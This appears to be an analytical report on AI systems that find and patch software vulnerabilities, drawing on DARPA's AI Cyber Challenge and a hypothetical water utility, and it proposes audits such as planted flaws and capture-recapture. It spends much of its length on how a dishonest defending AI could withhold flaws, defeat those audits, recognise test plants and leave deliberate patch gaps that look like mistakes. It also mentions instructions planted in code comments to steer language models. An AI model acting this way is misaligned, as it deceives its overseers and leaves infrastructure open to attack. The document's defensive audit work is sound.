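Schneier's last doubt is about the defending AI itself. Attackers will try to influence defensive AIs and the networks that connect them, and he thinks there might always be a "trusting trust problem". The phrase comes from a 1984 lecture by the computer scientist Ken Thompson. A compiler turns source code into a runnable program, and Thompson described one that secretly adds a back door to the programs it builds. Inspecting a program's source code won't reveal the back door. Schneier is thinking of outsiders who compromise the AI, but a misaligned AI or a dishonest operator would create the same problem.

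He also expects that as the easy flaws disappear, attackers will place more value on flaws that nobody else knows about, and he notes that major intelligence agencies already look for these. A defending AI that withheld its findings would collect this kind of flaw while its owner paid for the search.

Later that month, in *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, Schneier and Barath Raghavan (2026) asked which side would win now that Anthropic had announced a model able to find and exploit flaws without expert guidance. They think defence will, "eventually, probably", especially for phones, browsers and large internet services, which are easy to patch. For cars, electrical transformers and old banking systems, they think a few years of constant hacks may come first. They recommend putting equipment that owners can't patch behind restrictive, regularly updated firewalls.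 This is sensible advice for the utility's pumps, but it gives up on defence-dominance for them, because a firewall leaves their flaws in place.

### Late patching and the single flaw

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, object that arguments like Garfinkel and Dafoe's apply only to organisations that invest in defence. Google can use AI to find and fix flaws in its own code before release, but most organisations run old software, employ few security staff and install updates late. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40 per cent used two-factor authentication, and 19 per cent had given staff any security training in the past year.

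This has been less disastrous than it sounds because there are too few skilled attackers to target every vulnerable organisation. Murphy and Stone argue that many organisations have survived because they weren't quite worth the effort of attacking, and that AI will remove this protection by making each attack cheaper and letting attackers develop exploits sooner. A September 2026 post on Schneier's blog, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents found an exploit from only a rough idea of the flaw. So even if defence-dominance holds for the remote-access program, it may not hold for a utility that installs the new version a year late.

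The other common objection is that a defender has to close every flaw, whereas an attacker needs only one. Suppose the company closes 980 of 1,000 flaws, and attackers have a 30 per cent chance of knowing about each of the remaining 20. On average they know about six. The chance that they know about none is 0.7^20, less than 1 in 1,000. The company could leave at most one flaw open and still have better than even odds that attackers know about none.

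Many flaws allow only limited damage, and an attacker may have to get through several programs in turn, so this objection is too strong if it relies on every flaw being a way to reach the pumps. Garfinkel and Dafoe mention Stuxnet, the attack on an Iranian nuclear facility, which used four different zero-days in Windows. If outsiders have a 1 in 10 chance of getting through each of two separately built layers, and the layers fail independently, they have a 1 in 100 chance of getting through both. But if one AI searched both layers for flaws, it could hold back one flaw in each, and the layers would no longer fail independently.

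Part of the dispute is about what "favours" means. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Andrew Lohn (2025) points out that people use "balance" to mean the temptation to attack, the amount of damage, the spending on each side or the difficulty of the work. He thinks asking which side is ahead is probably not very useful, since the aim is to help defence either way. That works for a government deciding what research to fund, but a utility deciding whether to leave its pumps reachable from the internet needs to know how much is still open to attack.

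### Twenty-three contests between AI attackers and AI defenders

Most of this argument is theoretical. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested it by running 23 contests on Hack The Box, a training platform for hackers. In each contest, two teams received identical Linux machines with security flaws. Each team had one AI agent to defend its own machine and another to attack the opponent's, and all the agents used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agent had full administrator access, while the attacking agent started with only the other machine's network address. Each contest lasted 15 minutes.

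With two teams in each match, there were 46 runs. The defending agent patched at least one flaw in 25 of them (54.3 per cent). The attacking agent gained initial access, meaning it logged in or ran its own code on the opponent's machine, in 13 (28.3 per cent). If the true rates were equal, a difference this large would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time.

The defenders' lead disappeared when Balassone and colleagues counted a patch only if service was uninterrupted. Only 11 runs (23.9 per cent) met that standard. Defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login, and broke something. At the water utility, an AI like this might fix the login flaw but lock out the engineer on call.

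Seven runs, or 15.2 per cent, met the strictest measure, which required a patch, uninterrupted service and no intrusion at any point. This figure makes the defence look worse than it was, because 33 of the 46 machines were never broken into. Most of those 33 failed the measure because the defending agent patched nothing or a service went down. Counting all 33 as defensive successes would overstate the defence, since some survived only because the attacking agent was incompetent.

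On both stricter measures, Balassone and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between attack and defence, but they had too few runs to show that the two are equal. On the strictest measure, the data are consistent with anything from a 4-point lead for defence to a 30-point lead for attack. The true rate of complete defence could plausibly be anywhere between 8 and 28 per cent.

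There are other reasons not to build a plan on these numbers. The study used one AI model from 2025, on Linux machines only, and people had to redirect some of the agents. Fifteen minutes is very short for an attack with several stages. The first two authors work for Alias Robotics, which makes the software that ran the agents, and the paper ends with a call for defenders to adopt it.

The contest also couldn't measure how close the defenders came to finding every flaw, which matters most in Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument. The platform doesn't publish a list of the flaws in each machine, so an agent that patches one flaw scores a success whether the machine had two or 20. The contest didn't test honesty either. In three runs the defending agent detected a flaw but patched none, probably because it lacked time or skill, but an agent that had decided to leave the flaw open would have the same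 score.

### Adding honesty to the calculation

Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula needs one more quantity to account for an AI that withholds some of the flaws it finds. N is again the number of flaws. The defending AI finds a share d of them, and the company learns of and fixes a share r of those. Outsiders search independently and find a share a of all N flaws.

Outsiders find N × a flaws. The company has closed a share d × r of these, so the number that outsiders can still use is

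N × a × (1 − d × r).

The number that the AI has found and that remain open is

N × d × (1 − r).

If r = 1, the second number is zero and the first is Garfinkel and Dafoe's result, with a = A/N and d = D/N. For now, suppose the company fixes everything it hears about, so r is below 1 only if the AI withholds findings. The table uses N = 1,000 and a = 0.3.

| Share the AI finds (d) | Share of those reported and fixed (r) | Flaws outsiders can use | Flaws the AI has kept |
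|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 300 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 33 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 57 | 90 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 6 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 33 | 99 |

Without any defence, outsiders can use 300 flaws. An AI that finds 90 per cent of them and withholds 1 per cent of its findings cuts this to about 33, while an equally able AI that withholds nothing cuts it to 30. A company worried about ransomware gangs should be satisfied with either. Even an AI that withholds a tenth of what it finds removes about four-fifths of the flaws that outsiders could have used.

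The last column moves in the opposite direction. When the AI goes from finding 90 per cent of the flaws to 99 per cent, with r still at 0.99, the number outsiders can use falls from 33 to 6, while the AI's own collection grows from 9 to about 10. Once the AI finds more than about 97.7 per cent of the flaws, it holds more usable flaws than all the outsiders do. A slightly dishonest defending AI can therefore protect very well against everyone else without protecting against itself, and making it better at finding flaws does not fix this.

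Making the defending AI more honest helps, but the standard is very high. An AI that finds 990 flaws has to report about 99.9 per cent of them to bring the expected number withheld below one. For a national programme covering software with 100,000 flaws, the figure is about 99.999 per cent. The requirement rises with the amount of code because the danger depends on how many flaws are withheld, and even a tiny share of a very large number can be enough to take over the pumps.

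### Where the calculation is too simple

The formula counts all flaws equally, but an AI that chooses which flaws to keep can pick the ones that give control of the pumps.

The formula also treats the AI's omissions as unrelated to what outsiders find. An AI that wants the flaws it withholds to stay secret would report the ones outsiders are likely to find and withhold the obscure ones. In the row with d = 0.9 and r = 0.99, outsiders would then have 30 usable flaws instead of 33, the same number as if the AI were honest. The company couldn't detect the withholding by counting break-ins, because the AI would withhold only flaws that nobody else was using.

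If outsiders also get better AI, their share, a, will rise above 0.3. At a = 0.9, they have 900 usable flaws without a defence, 98 when the defending AI finds 90 per cent of flaws, and 18 when it finds 99 per cent. The defence still removes most of the usable flaws, but more remain than at a = 0.3.

A single value of r also doesn't show which failures produced it. The earlier example's rates for reporting (99 per cent), sound repair (90 per cent) and prompt installation (80 per cent) multiply to r ≈ 0.71. With 1,000 flaws and d = 0.95, about 273 of the flaws that the AI found remain open, although it withheld fewer than 10 of them. An AI that turned hostile could also use most of the others, though not those where it doesn't know that the patch failed. But people know about the reported flaws and can put a firewall in front of them.

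The AI's work can even harm a utility that never installs the fixes. Suppose outsiders can work out each flaw from its published patch. With d = 0.9 and r = 0.99, where r is now the chance that the company has published a fix, they would know of roughly 924 of the flaws in the utility's old version, up from the 300 they found themselves.

Real programs also change. Murphy and Stone point out that new features, suppliers' updates and even security fixes can introduce new flaws, so N can rise again after the company has reduced it. If developers add flaws faster than the AI gets them repaired, the company never reaches the part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve that favours it. Some attacks also don't need a software flaw, and Schneier expects attackers to turn to tricking users and stealing passwords as flaws become scarce.

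The formula may overstate the danger in one respect, because an AI that knows about a flaw may not be able to use it. An AI working in an isolated container may have no way to contact the utility, and may lose its notes when the company deletes the container. But if another copy of the same AI can read the code later, it can probably find the login flaw again without the notes.

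## Searching for vulnerabilities and checking that none were withheld

Contests and field results give fairly good evidence of how many flaws an AI can find. It is harder to measure how many of those it reports, partly because even an honest bug-finder discards most of the flaws it suspects.

### From a suspicion to a crash

Suppose the software company has an AI search for vulnerabilities in the remote-access program with the faulty login page. The AI, or an engineer, first writes a harness, a small program that passes an outside input, such as a device name, directly to the code under test. The company also builds the program with a sanitizer, a set of extra checks that stop the program as soon as it reads or writes memory it shouldn't. Without a sanitizer, a slightly over-long name might overwrite a few neighbouring bytes while the program kept running normally, and the flaw would go unnoticed.

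A fuzzer then runs the harness over and over. It starts with a few sample names, alters them at random, and keeps any version that makes the program execute code it hadn't reached before. This finds the login flaw quickly, because random changes soon produce a long name. Fuzzing works badly when the faulty code runs only under a condition that random changes almost never meet. For example, if the program accepts device names only inside a compressed, correctly formatted message, it will reject nearly everything the fuzzer tries.

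A language model can get past this by reading the code that unpacks the message and writing a script that produces valid messages. It can also start from the faulty line. It reads the instruction that copies the name, suspects that nothing limits the name's length, and traces the path from the network to that instruction. Then it writes an input, runs the program on it and checks how far the input got. If the program doesn't crash, the model revises its hypothesis and tries again. An input that crashes the program is a proof of vulnerability.

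These systems have improved in large part because they run the input. According to *In the last 3-4 months, AI models have made an immense jump*, a security researcher's post, people in 2025 mostly asked a chatbot to find bugs in a file and write a report, which usually produced AI slop. Newer agents test their ideas and use the results. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes a flaw in Little CMS, a colour-management library, that an AI can't see just by reading the code. The flaw spans several stages of the program's execution.

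### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The largest public test of such systems is DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final. Each finalist had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. Its system had to run for about 143 hours without human help.

The organisers took 54 million lines of widely used open-source programs in C and Java and planted flaws in copies of them. Zhang and colleagues explain that people wrote most of the flaws by hand, basing them on old ones but changing them so that they could not have been in any language model's training data. Each task covered either a whole program or only a recent change to it. A proof of vulnerability earned up to two points and a patch up to six. Systems also earned points for judging whether other tools' warnings were right, and for linking the warning,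 proof and patch for the same flaw. Late answers earned as little as half the points, and a system that submitted many wrong answers lost part of its score.

Team Atlanta, which won, combined several search methods. Kim, Han and colleagues (2025) explain in *ATLANTIS* that fuzzers respond differently to different programs, so their system ran three standard ones side by side and shared useful inputs among them. Language models wrote starting inputs and scripts for generating more. Another component treated the input as an unknown in a set of equations and solved for a value that would send the program down a chosen branch. Whenever a component crashed the target, a central manager reran the input in a copy of the organisers' set-up, compared the crash with earlier ones, and submitted it only if it was new. The incomplete logs contain 1,003 candidate proofs, of which 118 passed verification.

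Theori, which came third, used language models for most of the searching and kept fuzzing as a backup. Its pipeline, described in Theori (2025), starts with a huge number of suspected bugs. Some come from Infer, an older tool that flags operations it can't prove safe. In this set-up, about 99.9 per cent of Infer's warnings were false alarms. Other suspected bugs come from language models that read one function at a time, or several related files together. A model then rates each one as likely or unlikely to be real, for about a tenth of a cent. Only the top fifth go to an agent that investigates them thoroughly, at about 50 cents each. For 10,000 suspected bugs, the two stages cost about $1,010, compared with $5,000 for investigating them all.

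Each remaining suspected flaw goes to three agents running on different models, which race to write an input that triggers it. Theori's *Inside the brain of a hacking robot* describes a run in which the system began with a low-confidence report of a buffer overflow, the same kind of error as the login flaw. One agent confirmed the report and added detail, and another then crashed the program with an input containing about 64,000 copies of the letter A.

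Kim and colleagues credit Team Atlanta with 43 flaws and Theori with 34. The scores don't show which design is better, because Theori's system stopped working partway through the final. Theori scored highest for proofs of vulnerability on Java programs, which the organisers released mostly in the early phases, while the systems were still running. When Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary parallel fuzzer on the planted flaws under laboratory conditions, it found 34 of 63, which suggests that a system using only standard methods would have placed well if it ran reliably. The fuzzer found 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. The teams' systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, mostly because their language models could work out complicated input formats and conditions.

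### What the contest's figures mean

DARPA has published two sets of percentages for the final. It gave the number of planted flaws as 70 when it announced the winners in August 2025, but an editor's note in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) later corrected this to 63. The numbers of flaws found and patched did not change, so both percentages went up.

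| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, as announced | Final, as corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 70 | 63 |
| Found by at least one team | 22 (37%) | 54 (77%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched by at least one team | 15 (25%) | 43 (61%) | 43 (68%) |

DARPA doesn't explain which seven it removed. Zhang and colleagues also arrive at 63, after leaving out five programs that weren't scored because they came without harnesses, which may explain the difference. The old figure still appears elsewhere, including in DARPA's September podcast *AIxCC* (2025). The corrected release also wrongly describes 68 per cent as the share patched "of the vulnerabilities identified". That is the share of all 63 planted flaws; of the 54 identified, 80 per cent were patched.

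The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted, and every team's system found at least one. DARPA counts 18 of these flaws, six in C and 12 in Java, with patches for 11. The affected project's maintainers had meanwhile found and fixed one of the 18 on their own. Zhang and colleagues count 25 such flaws and 12 patches. Neither source explains why the counts differ.

DARPA puts the average time to a patch at 45 minutes, down from two hours in the semifinal, and the average cost at about $152 per successful task. In the slides *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, Carney, the official who ran the contest, counts a proof, a patch, a judgement on a warning or a bundle of linked answers as a success, so one flaw can produce several. Different teams also scored on the same flaws. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted flaws they found.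 At $152 each, that would pay for roughly 2,400 successes, but Zhang and colleagues' figures imply only about 430 correct answers after removing duplicates, so DARPA's figure probably includes many repeats. One team's system produced over 1,200 proofs for a single flaw before it crashed.

A budget for searching the remote-access program should be based on the cost of finding a new flaw rather than on $152. The search would still be inexpensive, and $6,600 would be a modest price for finding a dangerous flaw in a program that hundreds of utilities use.

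### From the contest to real software

After the final, DARPA offered the seven teams another $1.4 million for finding and fixing flaws in important software, up to $200,000 each. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by the end of this phase in March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database engine SQLite, and had earned $830,000. The systems had to change to find real flaws instead of planted ones and to write reports that people could read. Few operators of critical infrastructure accepted the offer of help, and Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five.

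All seven teams published their code, but Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *OSS-CRS* that more than half a year later the systems were still largely unusable outside the teams that had built them. Team Atlanta's system needed over 20 virtual machines in a cloud environment that the organisers had shut down. Chin and colleagues built a framework that runs such systems locally, moved Team Atlanta's system into it, and found 10 previously unknown bugs in eight projects, three of high severity.

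Separately, Google's Project Zero security team and Google DeepMind built Big Sleep, an AI agent that found a memory flaw in SQLite in 2024 by studying recent changes to the code and looking for mistakes similar to ones already fixed. SQLite's developers repaired the flaw before it reached an official release. Google's researchers also tried to find it by fuzzing, but failed after 150 processor-hours. In July 2025, Google announced that Big Sleep had helped it find another SQLite flaw, one that attackers already knew about and were preparing to use.

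*SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (2026) found that disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, with a growing share rated high or critical. It also reported that AI agents had found flaws in code that experts and fuzzers had examined for years. Of the credits it examined, 70 per cent went to people who had never been credited with finding a flaw before, up from 51 per cent in 2025. This is consistent with AI making the work easier, though public records can't show which tool each person used.

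The contest's veterans were calm when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and called it too dangerous to release publicly. They told Cybersecurity Dive that their own systems already did similar work for much less money. Theori sells one of these systems, so it has an interest in the comparison, and the article reports no test of its system and Mythos on the same code. Either way, companies in 2026 can choose from several AIs capable of searching their software, which also helps in checking whether any one of them is honest.

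### Where a flaw can drop out of the report

A proof of vulnerability, which is an input that triggers a reported flaw, can show that the flaw is real, but no input can show that the AI's list of flaws is complete. Formal verification comes closest to showing this, but it covers only the properties in its specification.

An AI that wanted to withhold the login flaw could simply rate it as unlikely. In a pipeline like Theori's, the first filter discards four-fifths of all suspicions, so this one would be hard to notice among thousands of others that deserved their low ratings. The company can at least require the system to save every suspicion with its rating, and have a different model investigate a random sample of the rejected ones. This won't help if the AI recognises the flaw while reading and never writes the suspicion down.

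An AI can also fail to report a flaw for many innocent reasons. Zhang and colleagues found that some systems threw away valid proofs because they tried each input once and the program crashed only on the second run. Systems that grouped crashes too coarsely counted five separate errors in one function as a single flaw. Detecting another flaw required a sanitizer that only one team had used properly. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested language models on files containing up to nine flaws and found that they tend to stop early. One model reported 91 per cent of flaws in C files with one flaw each, but only 39 per cent in files with nine. If the remote-access program has nine flaws in one file and the AI reports four, the company shouldn't conclude that the AI is hiding the other five.

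### Planting flaws to measure the miss rate

The company can estimate how much the AI leaves out by planting known flaws in a copy of the program. Someone outside the control of the AI's operators should choose the flaws and keep the list secret. If the AI reports 90 out of 100, its miss rate for flaws of that kind is about 10 per cent. The engineers should require a proof with each report, since otherwise an AI that flagged every line would get a perfect score. They should also spread the flaws out, because nine in one file would make the AI stop early, as *Beyond Single Bugs* describes.

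*Understanding Implicit Trust Errors in Core Carrier Networks* (2026) tested an AI tool on 22 known flaws in mobile-network software, and the tool missed seven, or 32 per cent. Because the sample was so small, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 16 to 53 per cent.

Detecting an AI that withholds only a few flaws takes far more plants. If an AI can find every flaw but withholds 1 per cent of them at random, the chance that it reports all of k plants is 0.99^k, so the company needs 299 plants for a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one omission. A realistic AI also misses some flaws by mistake. Even if the company knew that an honest AI of this type misses exactly 5 per cent, it would need around 3,100 plants for an 80 per cent chance of telling a 6 per cent miss rate from a 5 per cent one. The plants would also have to resemble the flaws that the AI has a reason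 to withhold. If it withholds only flaws that give control of the pumps, planting flaws that crash the login page will not expose it.

The test also fails if a dishonest AI can recognise the planted flaws. DARPA's contest had no reason to guard against this, because the teams wanted to find everything, but it shows how easily planted flaws stand out. According to Zhang and colleagues, some were back doors marked with the word "flag", as in hacking competitions. Every code change that contained a planted flaw was between 163 and 1,407 lines long, while every change without one was longer than 3,000 lines, so a system could have told them apart just by counting lines. If the test uses public programs, a model that remembers the original version can also look for differences.

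Planted flaws may also differ from real ones in unintended ways. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) gave 14 models 15 real flaws and 41 artificial variants to repair. The models often repaired the same real flaws, but their successes overlapped far less on the artificial ones. The study tested only repair, so it doesn't show how finding flaws would differ, but it is a reason not to assume that a miss rate measured on planted flaws also applies to real ones.

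A better source of test flaws is the company's own history. An old private version of the program contains mistakes that real developers made, and the company has since learned where some of them are. The AI can't tell these known flaws from undiscovered ones by their style. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) used 40 past code changes from a single organisation this way. Each had introduced a flaw that outside researchers, hired testers or the organisation's own engineers later found. The set is small, though, and leans towards flaws that people are good at finding. The approach also fails if the AI has seen the repaired version, so the company must keep later versions and their notes away from it.

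### Estimating the total from two lists

The second check estimates the total number of vulnerabilities without planting any. Two finders search the same code separately, and the estimate comes from how much their lists overlap. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

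Suppose the first AI reports 60 flaws in the remote-access program, the second reports 40, and 24 appear on both lists. The second AI has found 24 of the first one's 60, or 40 per cent. If it is equally good at finding the rest, its 40 reports are 40 per cent of all the flaws, so the total is

60 × 40 / 24 = 100.

The two lists together contain 60 + 40 − 24 = 76 different flaws, which leaves an estimated 24 that neither AI has reported.

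Suppose both AIs withhold the same 20 of the 100 flaws but still report 60 and 40 of the other 80. If their searches are otherwise independent, the expected overlap is 60 × 40 / 80 = 30, and the formula gives 60 × 40 / 30 = 80. The company sees 70 different flaws and believes that 10 remain, when 30 do. It can't detect the missing 20 from the counts, because the formula estimates only the flaws that at least one AI might have reported.

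The outcome differs if only one AI withholds. The next table shows several cases, each with 100 real flaws and the overlap set to its expected value.

| Case | First list | Second list | Shared | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both report everything they find | 60 | 40 | 24 | 100 |
| Both withhold the same 20 | 60 | 40 | 30 | 80 |
| The first withholds 15 of its 60 at random | 45 | 40 | 18 | 100 |
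| The first withholds 15 that it knows the second will miss | 45 | 40 | 24 | 75 |
| Both are honest, but half the flaws are easy and half are hard | 50 | 50 | 41 | 61 |

In the third case, the estimate is still right, and the second AI reports about six of the 15 withheld flaws. In the fourth, the company learns of none of the 15 and the estimate falls, so one dishonest AI can mislead the company as badly as two can.

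The last case involves no dishonesty. Each AI finds 90 per cent of 50 easy flaws and 10 per cent of 50 hard ones. The AIs agree on nearly all the easy flaws, which makes the lists look almost complete. Real models behave somewhat like this. *QuiLL* (2025) compared models from several developers and found that they largely identified the same flaws, and that no model could explain several of the others. The company should therefore treat the estimate as a minimum when two language models produce the lists.

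Chance also affects the estimate. With 100 flaws and honest, independent finders, the overlap will usually fall between 19 and 29, which gives estimates from 126 down to 83. An AI that withholds one flaw, or even five, changes the estimate by less than this. Errors in matching the lists can have a similar effect to chance. If the auditor fails to match four flaws that appear on both lists, the overlap drops from 24 to 20 and the estimate rises to 120.

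When few flaws are withheld, the second finder's list is more useful than the formula. If the first AI withholds five flaws and an honest second AI has an independent 40 per cent chance of finding each, the chance that it finds at least one is 1 − 0.6^5, or about 92 per cent. The company then has a working proof of a flaw that the first AI left out and can repair that flaw, though the omission alone isn't evidence of bad intent. Reducing the chance of missing any particular flaw to below 1 per cent would take 10 such finders, all independent of one another.

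### Choosing the second finder and the auditor

The company should therefore choose a second finder more for its independence from the first than for its skill. Team Atlanta and Theori built very different systems, but Carney's slides list OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini among each team's three most-used models, so the two systems could have missed the same vulnerabilities. The second finder should use a model that comes from another developer and wasn't trained on the first model's outputs.

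Adding a finder that doesn't rely on a language model is safer still. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), written before the finalists' code was public, sorts the teams by how much they relied on fuzzing and on language models, and a company could choose one from each end of that range. A plain fuzzer with harnesses written by people has no intentions. It also ignores comments in the source code, so an outsider can't compromise it by planting an instruction there to skip the login page. The same instruction might work on two language models at once. But a plain fuzzer will miss a lot, as it did when it found only 4 of the 23 Java flaws.

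Older code-scanning tools can catch other flaws that an AI misses. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) found that, of the flaws Snyk's own scanner had flagged, Claude Opus 4.6 reported all the database injections, but only 8 per cent of the missing limits on resource use and none of the flaws that let one website act in a user's name on another. Snyk sells the scanner, and the benchmark treats the scanner's findings as the reference, so the results are weak evidence of which is better overall, but they do suggest that the two look for different kinds of flaw. That makes a scanner a good second searcher, but it also makes the formula's estimate too high, because searchers with different specialities find few of the same flaws. Estimating each type of flaw separately reduces this error.

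The two finders must also work separately. Chin and colleagues' framework blocks direct network traffic between the systems it runs, but it passes their proofs and useful inputs from one to the other. This sharing helps when the aim is to find as many flaws as possible, but it ruins the comparison an audit needs. The auditor should therefore run the systems in separate campaigns and collect both lists before either system sees the other's. The first AI shouldn't know which finder will check it, because the fourth case in the table depends on predicting what the other finder will miss.

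Finally, the auditor must be someone the company's managers can't instruct. A manager who keeps a private list of flaws could order two AIs to omit the same ones, even if the AIs came from different developers. The utilities that depend on the program could jointly pay for the audit. The auditor would take the source code directly, run the second finder on its own machines and match the raw lists itself. It should also do the arithmetic itself. In *Apodex Discovery* (2026), an AI agent that had to estimate the size of a document collection by capture-recapture named the method but never carried it out, and its answer was about a tenth of the true total.

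An auditor with both lists holds a collection of unrepaired flaws, so it is a target for thieves and faces the same temptation as the manager. It should send each proof to the company's engineers immediately after recording it, and tell the utilities how many it has sent. The utilities can then ask about any flaws that remain unrepaired without learning how to exploit them.

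## Checking that a patch repairs the flaw and adds no new one

Testing a patch on a single input cannot prove that it is right. Suppose the AI's patch for the login flaw refuses any device name longer than 65 bytes, but the program has set aside only 64. A 65-byte name still overwrites one byte of the neighbouring memory, and that byte may record whether the password was correct. The AI could have written 65 by mistake or to leave a way in. Either way, the patch stops the 300-character name that the engineers have on file, and ordinary logins still work.

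### Rerunning the proof and the existing tests

The company starts by rebuilding the program with the patch and sending the 300-character name again. If nothing crashes, the patch may have worked, but the build may also have failed or the test may have timed out. Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *P2Patch*, therefore count three outcomes: the attack works, the patch blocks it, or the run is inconclusive. A patch gets no credit for an inconclusive run. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, run each proof ten times because some flaws trigger only some of the time.

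*The History Is the Detector* (2026) adds a useful step in which the AI, after testing the patched program, removes the patch and checks that the crash comes back. This makes it unlikely that something else had stopped the crash. The AI wrote patches for 23 findings, and all of them passed. But the recorded results are the AI's own transcripts, and the researchers didn't rerun the tests. A company that accepts such a transcript is trusting the AI that wrote the patch, even though the company could run the test itself for almost nothing.

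The next step is to run the program's existing tests, which catch patches that break ordinary use. *PATCHEVAL* (2025) describes a program that stored the results of recent logins and had a flaw that let an attacker plant a false result. An AI's patch stopped the known attack, but it also removed the password from the label the program used to store each result. This disrupted normal logins and caused the existing tests to fail.

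Existing tests are much better at showing that a program still works than that a flaw has gone, because developers write most of them to check features. *Why LLMs Fail* (2026) examined about 320 AI-written security patches for Java programs. Only 24.8 per cent fixed the flaw and kept the program working. Most of the rest failed in ways that a test would catch, but 10.3 per cent passed every functional test and left the program exploitable. For flaws in permissions code, which decides who may do what, this share was 35 per cent.

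A patch can also remove a flaw but break something that worked before. Le and colleagues describe a crash in a function of the programming language PHP that produces a range of numbers. One fix corrected the faulty condition. Another refused all input of a suspicious type, which stopped the crash but also rejected mixtures of numbers and text that PHP is supposed to accept. Both fixes passed the existing tests. At the utility, a patch like the second might refuse any device name with an accent, and the engineer on call would discover the problem only when "Zoë's laptop" couldn't log in.

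To measure this, Le and colleagues collected 112 old bugs whose developers had added a new test with their fix. Of the patches written by Claude Opus 4.7, the newest model they tried, 90.2 per cent stopped the known attack, but about a third of those failed the developers' new test. The older Claude Sonnet 4.0 stopped 77.7 per cent of the attacks, so newer models are improving. A maintainer would probably have sent back a patch that failed the developers' test, though a failure doesn't always mean that the program is insecure, as the PHP case shows.

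These tests are of little use if the AI can tamper with them or look up the answers. In an early version of Le and colleagues' set-up, the AI could read the folder containing the developers' own fix, and it produced a patch identical to that fix. Iranmanesh and colleagues' system restores any proof that the patching AI edits or deletes. The organisers of DARPA's contest went further and ran each patch against the proofs of all seven teams. The company can do something similar by keeping a few of its second bug-finder's proofs hidden from the AI that writes the patches.

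### Searching for variants of the flaw

For more than nine years, the Java library plexus-utils, which unpacks archives, had only a partial fix for a flaw that let an archive write files outside the folder the user had chosen. An archive could do this by including a file named ../escape.txt. In 2016 the developers added a check that the file's full path begins with the folder's path. But the check compared the paths letter by letter, so if the folder was /tmp/x/target, an archive could still write to /tmp/x/target_EVIL/f. The 2025 fix adds a slash to the end of the folder's path before comparing. Rerunning the original attack would not have exposed the gap, because the 2016 check did stop that attack.

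Iranmanesh and colleagues, who give this example, built a system that looks for such gaps. One AI agent writes a proof of vulnerability and another writes a patch. The first agent then attacks the patched program with a new input that exploits the same flaw, and each input that succeeds becomes another test for the next patch. They tested the system on 101 known vulnerabilities, using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, for both agents. In 41 runs, the attacking agent got past a patch that had already blocked the original proof.

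That figure is an upper limit on the number of runs with a different attack, because the system didn't check whether the new input was the old one in another encoding. The distinction matters little to the utility, since either kind lets an intruder in. The system allowed up to four rounds of further attacks, and in four runs the agent still succeeded in the last round.

After the extra rounds, the final patches blocked an average of 84.7 per cent of attacks that people had written separately and neither agent could see, compared with 78.1 per cent for patches that the same model wrote in one pass. The extra rounds raised the cost from $0.45 to $2.09 per flaw, a small expense for a program that guards pumps.

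Human developers also leave gaps in their patches. For 40 of the 101 vulnerabilities, Iranmanesh and colleagues wrote attacks that appear to still work after the official fix. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) lists incomplete fixes in the widely used Python packages PyYAML, Pillow and Django that led to new vulnerabilities. A gap in an AI's patch is therefore poor evidence of sabotage, which makes it easier for an AI that leaves gaps deliberately to pass them off as mistakes.

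For the login flaw, a fuzzer that starts from the 300-character name would soon try a 65-character name, and a sanitizer would stop the program at the overwritten byte. The fuzzer would miss the second copy of the flaw, in the code that serves the phone app, unless somebody had written a harness for that code. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) makes the general point that a patch can pass the old proof, the developers' tests and a round of fuzzing while the flaw stays reachable by another path.

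The search for variants also depends on honest reporting. If the same model writes the patch and then attacks it, a dishonest model can hide a gap it left. The company should have a different model attack the patch, and also run a conventional fuzzer.

### How often inspection finds a bad patch

An expert reviewer works back from the crash to its cause and judges whether the patch repairs the cause or only prevents the crash. According to *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, these judgements are usually reliable but take too much labour for reviewers to keep up with modern backlogs.

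Zhang and colleagues measured how much such a review adds. They gave two patching agents the flaws from the final of DARPA's contest, with a working proof and the crash record for each. The agents were Claude Code, a general programming tool, and MultiRetrieval, a small agent specialised in security patches. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Two independent reviewers then examined the patches that built correctly, stopped the proof from working and passed the functional tests.

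The table also includes *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair* (2025), which used the even older GPT-4o to stop crashes in an operating system's kernel. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes another entry in the table, an audit called PatchDiff. PatchDiff covered general bug fixes, and its reviewers looked only at patches that behaved differently from the developers' own fix.

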